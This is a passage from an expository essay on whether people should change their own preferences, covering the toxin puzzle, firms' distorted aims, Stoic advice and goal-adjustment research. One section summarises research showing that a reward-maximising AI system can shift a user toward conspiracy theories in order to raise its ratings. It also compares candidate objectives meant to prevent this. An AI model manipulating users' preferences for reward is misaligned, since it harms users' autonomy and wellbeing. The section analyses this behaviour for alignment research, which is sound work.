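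He gains 1 only if we value the coming year by his new weight. By his old weight, a year that brings him 20 is worth 16 whether or not he becomes more patient, so he gets nothing for giving up his evenings.

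## Commitment, planning and exploitation

The man would have a better reason to become more patient if his bank could tell how patient its customers are and offered the patient ones cheaper loans. He already wants a cheaper loan, so becoming patient could benefit him by his existing preferences. Nobody would have to compare his utility before the change with his utility after it.

An agent can gain in this way, by its original function u₀, when other people respond to what it wants and so change which outcomes are feasible. Let X(u) be the set of feasible outcomes when the agent has the function u, and let x(u) be the outcome in X(u) that u ranks highest. Adopting u is an improvement by the original preferences if

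u₀(x(u)) > u₀(x(u₀)).

In the bank's case, X(u) contains a cheap loan only if u is a patient function.

### Wanting something because the want pays

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, is a pure case of this kind. Someone offers a woman a million dollars if, by tonight, she intends to drink a poison tomorrow that will make her sick for a while. She doesn't have to drink it to collect the money. Suppose the money is worth 1,000 to her and the sickness −10. She would drink the poison for a million dollars, but by tomorrow she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her sick. She can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could intend to drink.

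MacIntosh (1992) argues in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* that she should come to prefer drinking the poison. By her present preferences, that would bring her 1,000 − 10 = 990, compared with 0 if she keeps those preferences. Once she prefers to drink, she can intend to, and tomorrow she will drink because she wants to. At each point she does what is best by the preferences she has then.

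Her reason for the new preference is unusual. People normally come to want something because it resembles what they already like or because it leads to something they want. Drinking the poison does neither, but wanting to drink it leads to a million dollars. MacIntosh adds that she must want to drink the poison for its own sake. If she wanted to drink it only as a means to the money, she would stop wanting to as soon as she had the money, and she would know this in advance.

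One objection is that the woman is acting in bad faith, like someone who makes herself believe a falsehood for a reward. MacIntosh replies that beliefs ought to follow the evidence, but that no similar standard applies to fundamental preferences. The woman still believes, correctly, that the poison will make her sick.

Her preferences may also seem incoherent, since this nausea will feel like any other nausea, which she hates. MacIntosh answers that she can hate all nausea except the kind she had to commit herself to in order to get a million dollars. The two kinds belong to different packages of events, so she can rank them differently without contradiction. If someone made her the same offer next month, she would drink again. He recommends making the smallest change to her preferences that will work, so that she goes on avoiding nausea in all other cases.

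Kavka objected to a similar proposal about nuclear deterrence because it asks people to corrupt themselves. MacIntosh replies that the new preferences look corrupt only by the standard of the old ones, which recommended the change. This is a good answer to the charge that she was irrational to change her preferences, but drinking the poison may still seem foolish. A friend who found her with the glass in her hand and the money already in the bank would probably tell her to pour the poison away, though on MacIntosh's view she has no reason to take this advice.

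She also has to be unwilling or unable to change back. If she expected to drop the new preference overnight, she would expect not to drink, so she could not intend to drink. She therefore needs enough control over her preferences to acquire the new one, which must then be stable.

MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational person's preferences would change as soon as she saw the point of changing them. Other people might need something like conditioning, and should weigh its drawbacks against the gain. He says those who cannot change their preferences at all should not count on getting the million dollars.

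Descartes thought people should stop wanting what they could not get, whereas MacIntosh thinks they should change their preferences so that they can get what they originally wanted.

The same reasoning applies to deterrence. Suppose that a nuclear attack on a country would cause 100 units of harm, and that retaliating would cause another 100. A leader who cares only about minimising harm would never retaliate. Suppose also that the enemy knows this, which makes the chance of an attack 50%, but that the chance would fall to 1% if the leader came to prefer retaliating after an attack. Expected harm would fall from 50 to 2, so a leader who wants to minimise harm has a reason to acquire that preference. MacIntosh suggests a preference for retaliating only against enemies whom the willingness to retaliate could have deterred.

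### Getting something after one has stopped wanting it

In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), MacIntosh defends the view with two offers about marbles. A boy with no marbles wants as many as possible. A girl with a large collection is tired of guarding it from him and offers him five if he comes to want exactly five. He should accept, since he originally preferred five marbles to none and will also be content afterwards.

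Now suppose she will give him five marbles only if he comes to hate marbles, and will then force him to take them. MacIntosh thinks the boy should accept this offer too. The boy will end up with five things he dislikes, but his present preference is to have marbles, not to enjoy them.

MacIntosh's defence depends on distinguishing satisfaction from utility. In his terms, a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if nobody wants it any more. A person gets utility only if they still want the thing when it comes about. He holds that a rational person aims at satisfaction. His evidence is that people buy life insurance to provide for their families after they die, when they themselves will get no utility from it.

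The insurance example shows that people can sensibly want things they will never enjoy, but it doesn't show that they should ignore wants they expect to have later. The payout does not frustrate a dead parent, but the marbles will frustrate the boy. MacIntosh replies that a person whose present and future preferences conflict cannot maximise according to both, and that future preferences matter to a choice only if the person cares about them now. Pettigrew's weighted sums are one way to give both present and future preferences some influence.

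The offer of five hated marbles is therefore good only from the earlier standpoint. The toxin offer and the first marbles offer are also good from the later standpoint, since the person ends up with what they then prefer. These two offers provide the stronger argument for control, because the reader doesn't have to decide whether to judge the change by the earlier or the later preferences.

A critic might also say that the boy who wants marbles will not survive to receive them, because a person is just their current preferences. MacIntosh replies that people by nature change for reasons. On his view, someone remains the same person when their new preferences develop rationally from old ones, but may not when somebody wipes their brain and installs new preferences.

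### Two firms that can choose their aims

An agent's rivals can respond to its preferences too. Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If A makes q units and B makes r, A's profit is q(12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. If both firms aim only to maximize profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

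Now suppose that A visibly adopts the aim of increasing sales as well as profit. It counts each unit sold as worth an extra w, perhaps because it pays its manager a bonus for sales. Its best output is then (12 + w − r)/2. If w is 3, A makes 6 units and B's best response is to make only 3. The price falls to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. A therefore earns more profit than it did when profit was its only aim.

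B can do the same. If each firm chooses the bonus that earns it the most profit given the other's bonus, both settle on 2.4.

| Aims | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seek only profit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only A also rewards sales (w = 3) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both also reward sales (w = 2.4) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

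Either firm benefits from controlling its aims if its rival cannot do the same. When both have this control, they earn less than they would with fixed aims, but neither would earn more by going back to pure profit-seeking on its own. If A did so while B kept its bonus of 2.4, A would make 3.2 units, sell them at 3.2 each and earn only 10.24. Customers gain when both firms control their aims, because they pay 2.4 instead of 4.

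As with the toxin, A's new aim has to last. Once B has settled on 3 units, A's most profitable output is 4.5 units, which would earn it 20.25. If B had expected A to go back to pure profit-seeking then, B would not have cut its output to 3.

This advantage extends well beyond the example. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study a broad class of games in which players can vary their actions continuously, as firms can vary output. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of the distortion raises that player's real payoff. The helpful distortion may be positive or negative. A player might gain by caring a little about a rival's success in one game and by being slightly spiteful in another.

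The proof works because a small distortion causes very little direct loss. Suppose A adopts a bonus of only 0.3. Its output rises by 0.2 to 4.2, which would lower its profit by 0.04 if B did not react. But B cuts its output by 0.1, so A sells its 4.2 units for 0.1 more each and gains 0.42. Its profit rises from 16 to 16.38. Near the profit-maximising output, the direct loss shrinks with the square of the distortion, while the gain from B's response shrinks only in proportion to it. The gain is therefore larger than the loss when the distortion is small enough and in the right direction.

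Heifetz and colleagues use this result to challenge the common argument that people and firms can be assumed to maximise their own payoffs because competition eliminates those that do not. In their model, types of players with higher real payoffs become more common over time, but the population does not settle on pure payoff-maximisers. Players inherit or imitate their preferences rather than choosing them. The result also implies that a player can usually gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences, which may be easier than changing their own.

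### When rivals cannot see the new aim

If B can't tell that A has started to value sales, B goes on making 4 units. A's output of 6 then pushes the price down to 2, and A earns 12 instead of 16.

Partial visibility can be enough for a small gain. Suppose A commits itself to making 4 + d units. B notices with probability p and otherwise makes 4, as it would against an ordinary competitor. A's expected profit is

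16 + 2pd − d²(1 − p/2),

which is greater than 16 if d is small enough, however unlikely B is to notice. But the gains are tiny when p is small. With a 10% chance of being noticed, the best A can do is earn about 16.01. A commitment to 6 units would pay only if B noticed more than two-thirds of the time.

Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which players with distorted preferences persist when rivals observe preferences imperfectly. They could not extend this result to games in general, because such games can have many equilibria close together, and whether a distortion helps can depend on the equilibrium.

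### Changing tastes in a poorly understood environment

New preferences can also help an agent that misunderstands its environment, even when nobody else responds to them. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod made this argument in *Coping with Complexity* (1984). A simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how new preferences could help.

A gardener has ten hours a week to divide between planting and improving the soil, and she cares only about the size of her crop. If she plants for p hours and works on the soil for s hours, she harvests p(2 + s) kilos. She believes that improving the soil makes no difference and that each hour of planting yields 2 kilos. She therefore plants for all ten hours and harvests 20 kilos, as she predicted, so she never learns that she is wrong.

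One year, a shortage of seed leaves her with four hours a week to spend on compost. She expects a harvest of 12 kilos and gets 36. She doesn't work out why, but she comes to value composting for its own sake, with each hour, up to four a week, worth as much to her as 3 kilos of crop. From then on she spends four hours on compost every week, because she thinks another hour of planting would yield only 2 kilos. Her harvest stays at 36 kilos, so she is better off by her original preference for a large crop.

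A gardener who reasoned better would have learned that compost works, and would not have needed to like it. The change in taste is useful because her taste is easier to change than her theory. But if good weather had caused the large harvest and compost did nothing, the change would have misled her, and she would now be harvesting 12 kilos a year instead of 20.

The gardener did not set out to change what she wanted, so her case is evidence that malleable preferences are valuable, but not that control over them is. She could change her tastes deliberately if she suspected that her understanding was poor. For example, she might try to acquire the tastes of neighbours with good harvests, without knowing which of those tastes mattered.

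### Plans, temptation and paid swaps

All these benefits require the new preferences to last for a while, and long plans need lasting preferences even more. Suppose a woman considers a three-year course that lowers her utility by 2 units a year and raises it by 10 at the end. If her preferences are stable, she gains 4. Now suppose there is a 20% chance after each of the first two years that she will lose interest and drop out. She finishes with probability 0.64, and her expected loss during the course is 2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 4.88. By her present preferences, the course is worth only 6.4 − 4.88 = 1.52. If the chance of dropping out were 40% each time, the value would be −0.32, and she should not start.

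Short-lived changes in preference can be just as troublesome. Pettigrew describes working all morning and wanting to spend five minutes on social media at 1 pm. He would rather not log on than stay for half an hour, but he knows that once he logs on, he will want to stay that long. His original preferences will return after he logs off. Suppose that by his preferences at 1 pm, five minutes is worth 10, not logging on is worth 6 and half an hour is worth 0. If he does what he most wants at each moment, he logs on, stays for half an hour and gets 0.

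One solution is to predict what he will do and not log on, which gets him 6 units of utility. He could also install an app that logs him off after five minutes. This is better than staying away if the app lowers his utility by less than 4 units. A third approach, which philosophers call resolute choice, is to make the best plan and stick to it. That would get him the full 10. Pettigrew objects that it would also bind a person to the first plan that covered their whole life, even if they later came to want something else.

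If his preferences did not change when he logged on, he would get 10 without an app or special resolve. An agent with enough control could arrange this by making its 1 pm preferences last until it had logged off. But the 1 pm preferences are easy to favour here because the change is brief and he regrets it afterwards. Pettigrew notes that people are less ready to side with the earlier self when the change is lasting and profound, as when someone becomes a parent.

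Shifting tastes can also cost money. Suppose a man owns a guitar, and a shop charges £20 to swap a guitar for a keyboard or a keyboard for a guitar. Whenever he owns one instrument, he soon comes to prefer the other by enough to pay the fee. If he swaps ten times in an afternoon, he ends up with the same guitar and £200 less. He is worse off by every preference he had that afternoon, since whichever instrument he preferred, he would rather have the guitar and the £200 than the guitar alone.

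The case is less clear if he swaps twice a year for five years. He again ends up with the guitar and £200 less, but he has spent five years playing whichever instrument he liked best at the time. If each swap was worth £30 to him, he may think the £200 was well spent.

Nobody could exploit him this way if he controlled his tastes and wanted to save money. Instead of paying £20 for a keyboard, he could make himself like the guitar again. He loses money because his tastes drift and he acts on each new taste without foreseeing the next.

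### Whether rationality requires steadiness

Philosophers describe a similar case, the money pump, in which someone's preferences form a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to trade C for B, then B for A, then A for C. She would then have C again and less money. Many decision theorists conclude that rational preferences never form such cycles.

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that this conclusion holds only for people who want to be steady. Decision theorists usually assess a person's actions by her preferences over outcomes, and the woman in the story made each trade because she preferred what she would get. According to Thoma, the money pump argument therefore fails by that standard, and it is convincing only because people judge the woman by something more basic, such as her desire to have money.

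If basic desires are the standard, however, the woman has other ways to protect herself. She could refuse one of the trades, even though she prefers what it offers, or temporarily adjust her preferences when she foresees a loss. Either way, she would keep her cyclical preferences most of the time. Thoma argues that these responses are a problem only for someone who wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

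She reaches the same conclusion about the other core rules of decision theory. One requires people to choose the option they rank highest, and another requires their rankings to be complete. A third, separability, roughly requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on what happens in circumstances outside both gambles. In her view, instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends, requires people to follow these rules only if they want stable dispositions to choose.

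If she is right, critics can't show that malleable people are irrational just by pointing out that they break these rules. They also have to show that such people want to be steady or would otherwise lose something else they want. The woman on the three-year course has a good reason to want steadiness, but someone who rarely makes plans may not.

Thoma's approach also makes temptation easier to resist. If Pettigrew's desire for half an hour online doesn't reflect his more basic desires, he can rationally log off after five minutes even though he would then prefer to stay online. This works only if the basic desires don't change along with the preferences, so it would not work for a person who joined a monastery and came to care about different things altogether.

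### When someone else makes the change

An agent that controls its preferences can decline any change it doesn't want, but it loses this protection if someone else picks its utility function. Judged by its earlier utility function u₀, the worst outcome they can cause has the lowest value of u₀(x(u)) over all the functions u they can give it. Adding functions can lower this value but never raise it. A malleable person may still do well when others shape their preferences, as children often do with good teachers, but the person's gains then depend on what those others are trying to achieve.

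*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of an AI system that can change its user's preferences. At each step, the system's action affects both the state of the world and the user's state of mind. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ, which serves as a utility function. Designers must therefore decide which of the user's reward functions to use when evaluating each action.

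In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this and rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100. Suppose the system can act ten times, and doing nothing counts as 0. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at the time of each action will show him conspiracy theories every time, for a total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. By Bob's original ratings, the same ten actions total −1,000.

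Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective of this kind, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a general result for users with two possible reward functions who cannot go back after a change. If the highest average reward the system can get is greater after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. For example, if a change reduces total reward by 50 at first but raises the average reward from 4 to 5 per step, the system makes up the loss after 50 steps.

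Making the system short-sighted is not a reliable solution. It would prevent influence that takes many steps or brings rewards slowly, but it could encourage clickbait, which gets more clicks now but lowers users' trust in the recommendations later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
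| Real-time reward | The user's ratings at the time of each action | May change users to get higher ratings |
| Final reward | The user's ratings at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The user's ratings at the start | May keep users from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The ratings the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve beyond that |
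| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences would have changed anyway | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's rating of the next action only | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The ratings of one reward function chosen as the correct one | Someone has to decide which function is correct |
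| Unambiguous improvement | Results at least as good as inaction by every reward function the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Judging everything by the user's initial preferences can also harm the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if he hated it once he became a poet. He would be in the same position as the boy with five marbles he hates, except that the boy could turn down the offer.

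Unambiguous improvement protects users best because it gives every self they might become a veto. In Bob's case, the system may therefore do nothing. This standard would also prevent a useful change if just one possible self objected.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that this criterion would often recommend inaction in practice. They argue that systems which interact with people can't avoid influencing what those people want, and should instead keep that influence within limits. As evidence of large-scale influence, they cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering users' feeds changed the emotions they expressed. The experiment shows that such systems can affect people's moods, but it is weaker evidence that they change people's fundamental preferences.

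One of the limits Kanwal and Tran propose requires the system to keep the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values below a set amount. Another, on endorsement, requires that the person's dissatisfaction with how the interaction went, judged at the end by their final preferences, also be below a set amount.

Bob could pass both tests after his conversion. He might be a conspiracy theorist with no inner conflict, grateful to the system for converting him. Protecting him would therefore depend on other limits that Kanwal and Tran want, such as those against manipulation and false beliefs. Bob would keep some control over what he comes to want if he set these limits before using the system, but he would have to rely on the company's judgement if it set them.

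## Evidence from people who give up unattainable wants

No complacency pill exists, so people who can't get what they want have to change their wants by slower and less certain means. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was once a slave in the Roman Empire, taught one such method. *Epictetusian Rationality* (Ponthiere, 2022) describes how he divided things into those in our power, such as opinions, desires and actions, and those outside it, such as health, property, reputation and public office. He advised people to desire and avoid only what is in their power. Someone who tries to avoid illness or poverty will sometimes fail and be unhappy, but Epictetus thought that someone who tries to avoid only their own bad conduct need never fail.

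*The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* also tells people to wish that things "happen as they do happen". Taken literally, this would give them the same desires as the desire machine. A farmer who followed it would want rain whenever it rained and drought whenever there was a drought. If his wish also covered his own conduct, he would be content even when he had ploughed badly. A farmer who wants only what is in his power wants neither rain nor drought. He wants to plough well and treat his neighbours honestly, so he has a reason to act in some ways and not others, and he can fall short by his own standards.

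The two pieces of advice are compatible if people should welcome only the events they can't control. Epictetus recommended welcoming them because he believed that the universe was divinely ordered and that people should align their wills with that order. A reader who doesn't share this belief can still accept his advice about what to desire.

### A model of Epictetus's advice

Ponthiere asks whether someone could follow the advice and still have coherent preferences. In his model, an outcome consists of an act, which the person controls, and a circumstance outside their control. Every act is possible in every circumstance, and the model doesn't use probabilities. The person can compare any two outcomes, and their preferences are transitive: if they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C.

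Ponthiere formalises the advice in two ways. The I account requires the person to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in circumstances, while the IB account requires indifference only between the best responses to different circumstances. In his example, a woman can garden or play the flute, and her body may be comfortable or in pain. The numbers below are made up to fit the two accounts.

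| Preferences | Garden in comfort | Flute in comfort | Garden in pain | Flute in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| I account | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| IB account | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

With ordinary preferences, the woman can reach 7 when she is comfortable but only 4 when she is in pain. On either of Ponthiere's accounts, she can reach 7 in both cases. In the model, bad luck therefore can't make her worse off, but she isn't necessarily doing well, because the preferences in both accounts would still fit Epictetus's advice if every number were 5 lower.

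Ponthiere proves that on the I account, she must rank gardening and playing the flute the same way in all circumstances. Suppose she preferred gardening when comfortable and the flute when in pain. On this account, gardening is as good for her in pain as in comfort, and so is playing the flute. Since she prefers gardening to the flute when comfortable, transitivity implies that she also prefers it when in pain, which contradicts the assumption. On the IB account, she can switch to the flute when in pain.

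The same result applies when people choose desires instead of acts. Suppose a candidate for public office would rather desire recognition if she wins and tranquillity if she loses. This preference is adaptive, because it changes with what is available. The IB account allows it, but the I account doesn't, because it requires her to rank the two desires the same way whether or not she wins. On the I account, then, a person who follows Epictetus makes one large change in preferences, by ceasing to care about things outside their power, and no later event gives them a reason to change what they want. Ponthiere counts this in favour of the I account, because adaptive preferences make it hard to judge people's welfare by whether their preferences are satisfied.

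He also proves that both accounts rule out prisoner's dilemmas. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated. Epictetus treats the other player's choice as a circumstance. On the I account, a player might rate her own cooperation 3 and her defection 1, whatever the other player does, and so she cooperates. This result is of limited help, because anyone who minds being cheated has different preferences and still faces the dilemma.

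The I account is also demanding. Someone who visits a sick friend would have to consider the friend's recovery and death equally good outcomes. Ponthiere leaves open whether anyone should adopt such preferences.

### Sour grapes and character planning

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians. If they care only about satisfying wants, they should see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. Elster also argued that if people's wants adapted to anything, a government that aimed only to satisfy those wants would lack guidance, just as an agent who chose all of its own preferences would.

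Elster distinguished the fox's change of heart from deliberate character planning. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing why. A Stoic wants her desires to fit the world and trains herself to make them fit. Elster thought most adaptive preferences were not autonomous, because circumstances had shaped them without the person's participation, but he made an exception for deliberate training.

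Awareness matters partly because the fox's preference might not survive it. If he realised that he thought the grapes were sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would have no reason to go on thinking so. The cellist could know why she had set out to prefer teaching and still prefer it. But awareness can also undermine a deliberately changed preference, as when Millgram's car salesman remembered how he had come to like useless accessories and declined to buy them.

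Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), separates several changes that people often call adaptive. The fox in Aesop's fable comes to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour. Some people habitually dwell on the faults of something they can't have. A man who has failed to win a promotion might spend a year telling himself how dull the job is, yet accept it at once when his employer offers it, because he has wanted it all along. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, someone actually stops wanting a thing because they are unlikely to get it and wanting it makes them unhappy, though they can still believe that it is good.

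Breakey defends this last kind of change by arguing that hopeless wants cause disappointment and anxiety, can be unpleasant in themselves, and conflict with wants a person could satisfy. One objection is that giving them up would narrow a person's life. Breakey replies that people can keep difficult ambitions if they are achievable, and can learn to value the pursuit as well as the result.

Breakey also thinks Elster defines deliberate change too narrowly. Someone who burns old photographs to get over a former lover is consciously shaping what they want, even without years of Stoic training. This is a fair point, but Breakey also counts largely unconscious changes. Those may make people happier, but they don't show control over preferences.

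### Contentment among deprived people

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about the political effects of adaptation. People who have long been poor or oppressed may say they are content, and a government that judged welfare by what they said would see little reason to help them.

Suppose a woman who never went to school tells an interviewer that she doesn't mind. She may wrongly believe that school is useless. She may still want an education but have learned that nothing she does improves her life, or that nobody cares what she wants. Or she may have stopped wanting it. If she still wants an education, the desire-satisfaction theory implies, as Sen holds, that she is missing something, and the interviewer has simply failed to find this out. If she has stopped wanting it, the theory implies that going without it frustrates none of her desires, and better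 interviewing would not solve that problem.

Breakey argues that most objections to adaptive preferences are about other changes, such as resignation or false belief. He notes that people who have almost no power over their lives tend to become resigned and unhappy instead of adapting. He suggests that some control over one's life may therefore be a need and not just a want, in which case complete contentment under severe oppression may be rarer than Sen's worry implies. He also notes that Nussbaum accepts some adaptation as harmless. For example, children who wish they could fly are better off when they stop wishing it.

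It can be good to satisfy a preference that someone should never have acquired. In Breakey's example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, free of her parents, she loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her now, though that doesn't excuse what her parents did.

If the origin of a preference doesn't settle whether it deserves respect, adaptive preferences may not need a special rule. Bruckner proposed in 2009 that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, a test that could apply to any preference. A woman who loves sailing because she grew up beside a lake owes her preference to what was available, but few people would say she should distrust it for that reason.

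This test has the same weakness as judging a nudge by whether people later approve of it. The woman who never went to school might examine her contentment and endorse it because her upbringing taught her that education is not for women.

### Dropping goals and taking up new ones

Psychologists have studied whether people feel better when they can give up goals they can't reach. Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues developed a questionnaire in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003) that measures two tendencies. Goal disengagement is how easily people stop working toward a goal and let go of their commitment to it. Goal re-engagement is how readily they find other goals and start working on them. People rate statements such as "I seek other meaningful goals" from "almost never true" to "almost always true".

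In their first study, 115 American undergraduates completed the questionnaire and reported on their well-being. Students who let go of goals more easily tended to report less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems, but no greater sense of purpose. Those who took up new goals more readily tended to do better on all three measures. Students who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically vary) higher on taking up new goals reported, on average, 0.30 standard deviations less stress and 0.49 more purpose, after adjusting for sex, race and how easily they let go of goals.

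Taking up new goals seemed to matter most for students who had trouble giving up unattainable ones. Among them, students who scored one standard deviation higher on re-engagement, the ability to take up new goals, had 0.61 standard deviations less stress. Among students who gave up unattainable goals easily, the difference was only 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The ability to find new goals may therefore compensate for difficulty giving up unattainable ones.

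A second study, of 120 adults in Montreal, found a different pattern in older people. Those aged 55 to 89 who gave up goals easily but rarely found new ones reported especially low emotional well-being. Wrosch and colleagues suggested that such people might do better to keep an unattainable goal than to have nothing to pursue. But the study had only 58 older participants, and the evidence that new goals helped those who gave up goals easily was weak (p = 0.08). The third study had 45 participants, all parents, 20 of whom had a child in treatment for cancer.

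Haase and colleagues (2021) cite a meta-analysis of 31 samples by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath. The correlation with quality of life was 0.08 for disengagement and 0.19 for re-engagement. Squaring these correlations shows that disengagement shared less than 1% of its variation with quality of life, and re-engagement about 4%. People who disengaged more easily generally had slightly fewer symptoms of depression, but in samples at risk of depression they had slightly more.

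### Flexible people

Brandtstädter and Renner (1990) studied a broader trait. They distinguished tenacious goal pursuit, in which people try to change their circumstances to suit their goals, from flexible goal adjustment, in which they change their goals and preferences to suit their circumstances. These resemble the cellist's two routes.

The newest review, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025), covers all three tendencies and combines 1,421 results from 235 studies. The table gives each tendency's average correlation with well-being, such as life satisfaction, and with distress, such as anxiety and depression. The last two columns include only experiments and studies that followed people over time.

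| Tendency | Well-being | Distress | Well-being, stronger designs | Distress, stronger designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.03 (no clear link) | −0.12 | No clear link | −0.12 |
| Re-engagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.29 | −0.17 |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.28 | −0.26 |

The samples behind these figures are large. The well-being results cover about 11,700 people for disengagement, 6,400 for re-engagement and 47,000 for flexibility.

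Dropping a goal therefore seems to be associated with slightly less distress, but not with greater well-being. Antifrustrationism would predict roughly this if distress measured only frustration. It fits less well with the finding that people who take up new goals report more purpose and satisfaction as well as less distress. The averages can't show whether a particular person should drop a goal without having another, and the study of older adults is a reason for caution.

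Flexible people also don't seem to give up on everything. Riddell and colleagues found that flexibility correlated with progress on goals (0.16) and with persistence (0.09), although the latter figure came from only three studies. Someone who can change a plan when it fails may be better able to keep pursuing its larger aim. People who readily disengaged, however, tended to make less progress (−0.13).

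### Whether adjustment causes well-being

Causation could run the other way. Haase and colleagues noted that psychologists had hardly studied where the ability to adjust goals comes from, and proposed that well-being helps people take up new goals. A person who is cheerful and sleeping well probably finds it easier to join a choir than someone who is exhausted.

Riddell and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell cause from effect. They list positive mood both as a possible cause of re-engagement, with a correlation of 0.37, and as a possible result of it, at 0.30. A correlation has no direction, so these figures mainly reflect which explanation each study set out to test. Optimism may also produce both flexibility and well-being. Its correlation with flexibility was 0.58, higher than the correlation between flexibility and well-being.

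About 36% of the studies either followed people over time or were experiments, and their results were similar to the rest. This is some evidence that adjustment helps. But following people over time doesn't rule out a common cause such as optimism. Because the review pooled those studies with the experiments, its averages can't show what would happen if researchers helped randomly chosen people let go of a goal.

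Disengagement also had a correlation of 0.16 with poorer physical or social functioning. This may be because giving up goals leaves people with less to do, or because illness forces them to give up goals. The correlation did not appear in studies with stronger designs. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that weak or negative findings had gone unpublished. Riddell and colleagues rated the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality.

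### Goals, preferences and utility

These findings are about goals, and a person can drop a goal without changing any fundamental preference. Because she thinks she would fail, the cellist might stop auditioning, stop thinking about auditions and score highly on disengagement. If someone then offered her an orchestra seat, she might take it immediately, because she still ranks it above teaching.

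Taking up a new goal doesn't show that the cellist's preferences have changed either. For Riddell and colleagues, re-engagement includes finding another way to reach the same higher aim. If the cellist joins a string quartet because she wants to perform, she has a new goal but the same underlying want.

Flexible goal adjustment is closer to a change of preference, since it includes revising one's priorities and standards. But it also includes seeing a situation more positively, which may change only a person's beliefs. Most studies of all three tendencies used questionnaires about how people usually respond to setbacks, and did not test whether someone who had given up a goal would still choose it if it became available.

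The wants that matter most may also be the hardest to give up. Riddell and colleagues cite research showing that people find it harder to give up goals that reflect their own interests and values than goals they pursue under pressure. A student who easily drops a law degree that her parents chose for her may still find it hard to stop wanting to be a musician.

The questionnaires are also about what people do when they have to stop pursuing a goal, so they give no support to dropping a goal one could still reach, as Faith would do by taking the pill.

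Finally, reported well-being differs from utility, because a preference can be satisfied without the person knowing, as with the composer's lost quartet. For a hedonist, these studies are weak but relevant evidence that adjusting one's goals makes life better. If well-being instead consists in satisfied preferences, lower stress benefits people only to the extent that they prefer it. If the cellist gives up auditioning and sleeps better, she may report greater well-being while still wanting the orchestra seat as much as ever.
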